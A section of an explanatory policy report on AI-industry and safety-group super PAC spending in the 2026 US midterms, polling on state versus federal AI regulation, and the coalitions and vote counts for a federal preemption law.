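Bores, whom Leading the Future attacked, lost narrowly even though his side spent more than twice as much. The result weakens the idea that AI money wins elections at least as much as it supports calling the race a victory for Leading the Future. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had once worked for Nadler, who picked him as his successor. A Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev also cites his ties to the city's political establishment and support from Michael Bloomberg's super PAC.

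The industry also gained little on policy, because Lasher supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that candidates who favored regulation were "far from silenced".

Public First spent $19.3 million backing Bores, who lost. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers hoped to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Their spending may have kept him competitive, but nobody can say how he would have done if both super PAC networks had stayed out. Bores thought the spending had made voters pay more attention to AI.

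### Advertisements about other things

Many ads that AI donors fund do not mention AI. Before the March 2026 Republican primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a candidate for an open House seat. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad did not mention AI directly, but it cited his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

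The reporter Matt Sledge told The Intercept (2026) that industries run ads on unrelated subjects because few voters want to elect a candidate for being friendly to AI or cryptocurrency, but a candidate who wins will remember who paid for the ads. The tactic makes sense for a donor who wants access. Gober's victory is therefore not evidence of what Texas Republicans think of state AI laws, because the ad never raised the subject.

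Leading the Future presented its record in the primaries as support for its cause. It claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, and its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that its candidates understood "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". The Illinois record was mixed. A map by the Guardrails Alliance (2026), an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, shows that the network spent $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won her Democratic primary, and $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his.

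Win rates are also weak evidence of a super PAC's influence when it can choose easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. AI groups were just as cautious in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

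South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, first in her primary runoff, which she won, and then in the general election. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who used the industry's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline." The money may therefore have done Graham some harm, but Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas that night, and she could well have lost without it.

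Public First's clearest success came in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican whose office had published the congressional letter urging the Commerce Department to act against state AI laws. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had received $977,000 in primary support from a group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The national swing is enough to explain this result too. The same swing defeated Rhett Marques of Alabama, a Republican whom Public First had spent $960,000 to support in his primary.

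Some AI groups also spent money against their donors' presumed interests. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the conservative AI group Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 supporting Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the 2025 amendment that removed the moratorium. Collins lost. The group probably cared more about a Republican majority than about her record on state AI laws.

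### Whether the spending frightened other lawmakers

A super PAC can lose most of its races and still succeed if politicians it never targeted decide not to regulate AI. The writer Molly White thought that influencing other politicians was a main purpose of the New York fight. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she said that one junior member would have little effect on AI law but that both networks were "sending a message to other candidates". Newsday reported that Bores warned the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress.

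It is hard to detect whether super PAC spending deterred state legislators, because deterrence consists of bills they don't file. A strong effect should have reduced the number of AI bills after November 2025, but state lawmakers introduced more in 2026 than the year before. The Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill unanimously in May, two months after Leading the Future spent about $2.5 million on congressional primaries in the state.

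The Illinois vote is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI supported the bill. A super PAC that depends on donations from OpenAI's president would have had trouble punishing legislators for voting with his company. A vote on a bill that every large developer opposed would be a better test.

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, essentially all of it against Bores. It spent nothing against Republicans, though several prominent ones were defending state authority. The threat of attack may have worked so well that the network seldom had to carry it out, or the attack on Bores may have backfired, leading its strategists not to repeat it. The second explanation fits better because AI super PACs cut back sharply after June. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

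The spending could still have affected individual politicians. A state legislator who hopes to run for Congress has more to fear from a federal super PAC than a colleague who plans to stay in the legislature does. Researchers could check whether legislators with congressional ambitions sponsored fewer AI bills, or accepted weaker amendments, after Leading the Future named its first target. The evidence so far shows only that the spending did not stop states from legislating. Nobody has shown whether it made their bills milder.

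Super PAC spending may frighten fewer people from now on. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent $64 million in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. In October, even OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, the AI super PAC Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to pay for two more campaigns the size of the one it ran against Alex Bores.

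### What the November result means for preemption

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press counts cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They will have 56 senators in January, and an early estimate gave them as many as 261 of the 435 House seats.

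AI was part of the campaign but probably did not decide it. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this was not "the AI election", except in some local races and ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gave AI more weight and said that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but those votes concerned land, power and water. Someone who opposes a nearby data center may have no view on whether California or Congress should regulate frontier models.

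Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is a fair description of who will run Congress, but it overstates the super PACs' importance. Stan reported that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, as one would expect if the parties' fortunes mattered far more than AI money. Hashim's statement that safety PACs "won big" also overstates their importance.

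The election result matters for preemption mainly because Republicans will lose their majorities in both chambers in January, so they will not be able to override state laws without Democratic votes, even through budget reconciliation. Rijo (2026) wrote in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans for preemption, though those plans had already failed twice while the party controlled both chambers.

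Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were preparing many bills on AI systems and data centers. Hashim expected a frontier law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, to pass within the first few months of 2027. Two weeks later, Lori Trahan proposed a federal floor, which made part of that forecast look sound.

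The rest of the forecast is more doubtful. Hashim reasoned that Democrats have less need to compromise and that defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. But Democrats still need four Republican senators to end debate, and Collins, who might have been one of the easier ones to persuade, has lost her seat to a Democrat. Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Hashim thought Trump might sign a strong bill anyway, because he hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him to this defeat. That is possible, but it depends on a guess about how Trump will react.

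If Congress does nothing, the states will probably do more. Democrats also won several governorships, and Bracy (2026) took this as a sign of further state oversight in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but saw a chance of a federal standard. The industry's allies in Congress are losing the power to write a single national rule, though more state laws would strengthen the industry's case for one.

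Companies that want such a rule will therefore have to win over Democrats. Leading the Future spent $10.6 million supporting Democratic candidates, about a quarter of its total, and concentrated its general election money on safe seats. This could be the most useful money the network spent, because some of those candidates will sit in the majority that decides whether Trahan's minimum standards also become the most that states can require.

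## Why the split does not follow party lines

Republicans have taken both sides in every round of the preemption fight since May 2025, and Democrats have divided whenever someone proposed trading state power for strict federal rules. There are four common explanations: some politicians may be defending the states on principle, many in both parties distrust large technology companies, industry wants a single rule once states begin to regulate, and parties may favor whichever level of government they control. Each explains some of the recorded positions but not others. Polls are a useful starting point because they show how far politicians are following their voters.

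### What voters say, and how the question changes it

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the most neutral survey. In February and March 2026, the center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or state governments should "take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence". Just over half chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and a third were unsure.

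Other polls seem to contradict each other. In November 2025 TechNet, the trade association that later fought the Illinois audit, had Morning Consult ask voters to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) shows a large majority for the single policy. The same month, YouGov asked voters whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* reports that voters opposed this by three to one. The institute is a conservative think tank that opposes preemption. It also published *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which accuses Republican leaders of trying to "jam preemption" into must-pass bills.

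| Poll | Sample | Question | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 | Should Congress block states from regulating AI? | 19% yes, 57% no | 25% yes, 43% no (Trump voters) | 14% yes, 70% no (Harris voters) |
| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | One national policy or 50 state ones? (asked the second time) | 75% national, 25% state | 76% national | 72% national |
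| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Who should take the lead? | 52% federal, 15% state | 47% federal, 15% state | 57% federal, 15% state |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Has government done too little to regulate AI? | 68% yes | 58% yes | 80% yes |

A voter can want both a federal lead and states that remain free to act. A federal floor would satisfy both, but none of these questions offered one. TechNet also gave no "don't know" option on its main question. Excluding the unsure, 78 percent of Annenberg respondents favor a federal lead, which is close to TechNet's result. TechNet's number is therefore a fair measure of support for national rules, but poor evidence that voters want Congress to override state laws.

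The answer choices in a poll affect its results more than the arguments it presents. TechNet asked respondents its main question twice, before and after more than a dozen items, mostly about China, startups and the burden of 50 sets of rules. Support for a single policy rose only from 71 to 75 percent. TechNet's summary also overstated one result. It reported that 68 percent thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question had said "national security standards", which is a much easier statement to agree with.

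Poll answers can also change when the question mentions children or parties. In May 2025, Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters. When the wording involved children's safety, 68 percent of Republicans opposed a ban on state laws, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans opposed the moratorium itself by a narrower 50 to 31 percent. The progressive group Demand Progress (2025) asked whether Democratic leaders should "work hard to block Republicans’ policy" or work with the Trump administration on a compromise, a question that a Democrat could answer without any opinion about AI.

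The mention of the military bill in the November question probably had little effect on the responses. In a June 2025 YouGov poll of 763 voters, 55 percent opposed the moratorium and 18 percent supported it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025).

Republican and Democratic voters differ more over how much to regulate AI than over who should do it. Even on regulation, they are closer than Trump and congressional Democrats are. In 2025 the University of Maryland found that 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats would require AI programs that make decisions about people to pass a government test before use. By September 2026, nearly two-thirds of voters wanted AI regulation and Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors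 Democrats*. But a third of Trump voters had no opinion on blocking state laws, so Republican politicians can take either side without defying most of their voters.

### States' rights as a principle

A politician who believes in states' rights should oppose preemption whatever the federal rule contains. Marjorie Taylor Greene took that position when she wrote that states must keep the right to make laws on "AI and anything else" (LexisNexis, 2025). Chip Roy was also consistent with this principle when he rejected preemption even in a bipartisan bill with strict duties.

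DeSantis attacked preemption that came without a federal framework, and Blackburn was willing to accept it once Congress had protected children. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually campaigns for a smaller federal government, led a coalition letter in January 2026 asking Congress to override certain state AI laws for a limited period. The letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), called preemption "a sensible and well-established legal tool".

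The White House has not deferred to Republican states either. Early in 2026 it sent Republican lawmakers in Utah a one-sentence memo opposing HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish their plans for limiting harm. The White House called the bill "unfixable", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll*.

Democrats do not appear to be defending federalism for its own sake. When Trump moved against state laws in late 2025, Senators Ed Markey, Amy Klobuchar and Cory Booker objected that he was providing too few guardrails. Nine months later Klobuchar was negotiating a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing some of their laws.

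### Distrust of large technology companies

Distrust explains more of the resistance because both parties share it. It unites Hawley with Blumenthal, and it put DeSantis on the same side as the unions. Michigan Public (2025) described Republicans as divided over AI regulation, with Trump's faction welcoming the support of technology billionaires.

The bipartisan House draft met the same suspicion in June. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, released polls of likely voters in the two lead sponsors' districts. It said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave states nothing in return. The first charge was accurate for rules on AI development, but the second was wrong because the draft would have imposed new federal duties, including an outside check on developers' safeguards that no state required.

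Politicians who distrust AI companies still disagree about which government should regulate them. Hawley and Blumenthal want the federal Energy Department to test advanced models, while DeSantis wanted Florida to act. Distrust also poorly explains the vote in Illinois, where the House unanimously passed a frontier AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. If distrust decided votes, the companies' support should have made lawmakers suspicious of the bill. Distrust mainly leads politicians to demand more from a federal deal, such as strict duties on the companies or a right to sue them, before giving up any state law.

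### Industry's demand for one rule

Companies often ask for federal regulation once states begin to regulate them. In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian used this pattern to explain the first major federal laws on air pollution. They argued that the car and soft coal industries, threatened with inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, sought uniform federal standards to override them. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, built on this argument and called the pattern "defensive preemption".

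In the fight over car emissions standards, states' rights was a useful argument for people in both parties who wanted stricter rules. Carmakers tolerated California's standards while no other state had any, the political scientist David Vogel recounts in BloombergQuint's *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018). When New York merely talked about writing its own, carmakers went to Washington, and in 1967 the House voted to preempt the states. Robert Kennedy, then a Democratic senator from New York, advised California's senators to make the matter a states' rights issue. One of them, the Republican George Murphy, proposed a waiver for California, according to Stanford University's *California’s Vehicle Emissions Fight Continues 50-Year Struggle*. Congress granted it, which allowed California to set stricter standards than the federal one.

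OpenAI and Google acted even sooner, asking the White House for preemption in March 2025, six months before any state had a frontier AI law. California's SB 1047 had come close enough to becoming law to worry them, as New York's plans had worried the carmakers.

The theory also covers people who want more regulation. DeShazo and Freeman, using climate change as their example, argue that state laws leave these people unsatisfied too, since no state can solve such a problem alone. Both sides then turn to Congress at the same time, which the two scholars call "hitting the regulatory sweet spot". September 2026 looked much like that. AI executives, the governor of Utah and two dozen Democratic attorneys general all asked for federal rules within a few weeks, but Congress passed nothing.

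DeShazo and Freeman expected climate legislation to include a cap-and-trade system soon, which would limit emissions and let companies buy and sell permits, but Congress never enacted one. In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) attributes the failure to regional interests, since most states depended on coal or natural gas for electricity and would have lost money for years. He also thinks federal air pollution law passed in 1970 because industrial states with their own controls wanted to impose costs on less developed competitors.

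Regional cost should be a smaller obstacle for AI. A frontier law would apply to only a handful of companies, and most states have no frontier developer to protect. Johnston's account of 1970 also applies poorly to AI, because a developer cannot avoid California's frontier law by moving to Texas if it still offers its models in California.

In September, most companies wanted a federal law to replace state laws, while the attorneys general wanted one in addition to them. Defensive preemption explains why the companies started going to Congress when they did and why they keep returning. It does not explain why some Republicans turn them down, or why Anthropic, which would gain as much as its rivals from a single rule, endorsed a federal floor in December 2026.

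### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave a name to alliances between people with moral aims and people with money at stake. His example was laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because bars are their competitors.

The coalition for state authority looks similar. Parents' groups and safety nonprofits make the moral case, while the Teamsters and Nashville's music industry have jobs and income to protect. In Yandle's account, labor can also play the bootlegger's role. He wrote that industry and labor both look to regulators for protection against rivals, new technology and "losses that threaten profits and jobs". Driverless trucks threaten the Teamsters in this way. The union's safety argument may still be right, since a Baptist and a bootlegger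 can want the same law for different reasons.

Preemption has its own version of the alliance. Some of its supporters sincerely worry about China, and the companies beside them would save money.

Anthropic is harder to classify. Bootleggers profit from laws that restrict others, but the frontier laws Anthropic supported fall most heavily on companies like Anthropic. Its proposal for a federal limit on the pace of development fits the theory better, because it could preserve the leading company's position.

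Yandle's alliance between bootleggers and Baptists is also stable only while one law serves both partners. A Sunday closing law automatically serves both, but a federal statute on frontier models could satisfy the safety nonprofits without helping truck drivers.

### Who controls Washington

Since January 2025, Republican leaders in Washington have mostly wanted federal power over AI and Democratic leaders there have mostly defended the states, as expected if parties favor the level of government they hold. That explanation fits less well outside Washington. In May, Politico's *Poll* (2026) described Trump's plans for AI as clashing with Republican leaders in the states.

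The office a politician holds explains the recorded positions better than party does. Some Republican governors opposed the moratorium, some Democratic governors signed frontier laws, and state legislators of both parties wrote joint letters against preemption. A governor loses authority under a federal ceiling even if an ally wrote it. Exceptions include the Florida House speaker, who deferred to Washington, and Spencer Cox, who asked Congress to act.

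In early 2026, Democrats were ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to want the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation, even though Trump was president and Republicans controlled Congress. This contradicts the theory that voters prefer whichever level of government their party controls.

If the theory is right, Democrats should have become more open to federal rules that bind the states after they won Congress in November. Trahan instead moved from a partial ceiling to a floor. This may not count against the theory, because Democrats won only the power to write a law. Trump's appointees will carry it out until January 2029, and under a ceiling there would be no state rules to fall back on if they carried it out badly. A better test will come when one party again holds both Congress and the presidency.

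### The precedent of privacy law

An earlier federal privacy bill divided Democrats in 2022, when they controlled the House, the Senate and the White House. The bipartisan American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have overridden most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 to 2, and both votes against it came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also of California, objected that it did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and she never brought it to the floor. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell withheld her support because she thought its enforcement was too weak.

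Two years later Cantwell wrote her own privacy bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State. The American Privacy Rights Act would also have overridden most state privacy laws, but it gave people a broader right to sue. This time House Republican leaders objected, and the committee canceled its markup in June 2024.

Which party controls Washington explains little of the split. Democrats blocked a federal rule while they held power, and Republicans on the committee voted for one while out of power. Pelosi and her California colleagues stood to lose a strong state law. The same interest in protecting state law is visible in AI. Governors without frontier laws led the work on the compromise principles of November 2026, while New York's attorney general led the demand for no preemption. That interest does not always decide a politician's position, since Scott Peters, a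 California Democrat, backed the June House draft.

Cantwell's record is the most useful guide to the next Congress. She has been willing to override state law for federal standards she considered strong, and has rejected those she considered weak. She took the same approach to frontier AI in September.

### Four outcomes and the votes for them

Congress has four broad options: pass no law, combine weak duties with a ceiling, combine strong duties with a ceiling, or combine strong duties with a floor. The table ranks these for each group from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The rankings are inferred from statements, votes and lobbying, because none of the groups has published its own.

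| Group | No federal law | Weak duties, ceiling | Strong duties, ceiling | Strong duties, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump White House | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Most large developers except Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Republicans who would accept duties to get one rule, such as Obernolte | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| States' rights Republicans, such as Roy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Republicans who want strict rules, such as Hawley and Cox | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
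| Democrats open to a trade, such as Klobuchar | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety nonprofits | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic since December 2026 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Democratic attorneys general and the AFL-CIO | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these rankings are guesses between close alternatives. Cox might prefer a strong ceiling to a floor, because he asked for a consistent national framework. Anthropic circulated a draft with a ceiling as recently as October. Cruz and Cantwell may also disagree about what counts as "strong". Cruz was willing to discuss a duty to prevent catastrophic risks, while Cantwell wants audits before release, so she could reject as too weak a bill that he considers strong.

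If a bill fails, there will be no federal law, so each group will compare a proposal with that outcome. Hardly anyone ranks it first, but 60 senators and the president must still prefer a proposal to having no federal law. From January, the Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans.

Trump would probably sign a bill that combined weak duties with a ceiling. Even if all 44 Republicans voted for it, it would need 16 Democrats, and every Democratic group in the table ranks that option last. Republicans like Hawley would probably vote no, so the bill would need even more Democrats.

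A strong bill with a ceiling draws support from both parties but loses some members of each. If 12 Democrats sided with the attorneys general and the unions against it, leaving 44 in favor, the sponsors would need 16 Republicans to end debate. Trump might veto the bill, because the White House prefers no law to this one. Overriding the veto with the same 44 Democrats would take 23 Republicans.

A federal law that imposes strong duties and lets states go further could keep the Democrats together, and would need only four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. It is also the outcome the White House likes least. If every Democrat voted to override a veto, the override would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and at least 29 in the House, where an early count gave Democrats as many as 261 seats.

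Having no federal law has the great advantage of requiring no votes, but its appeal to the companies depends on the states. If more states pass frontier laws and the new ones conflict, developers that now prefer no law to strict federal duties could come to prefer the duties, as carmakers did when New York considered regulating smog. Republicans who listen to them might follow, and Trump would then have less reason to veto a law that combined strong duties with a ceiling on state rules. Democrats would still have to decide whether to accept a ceiling instead of a floor.
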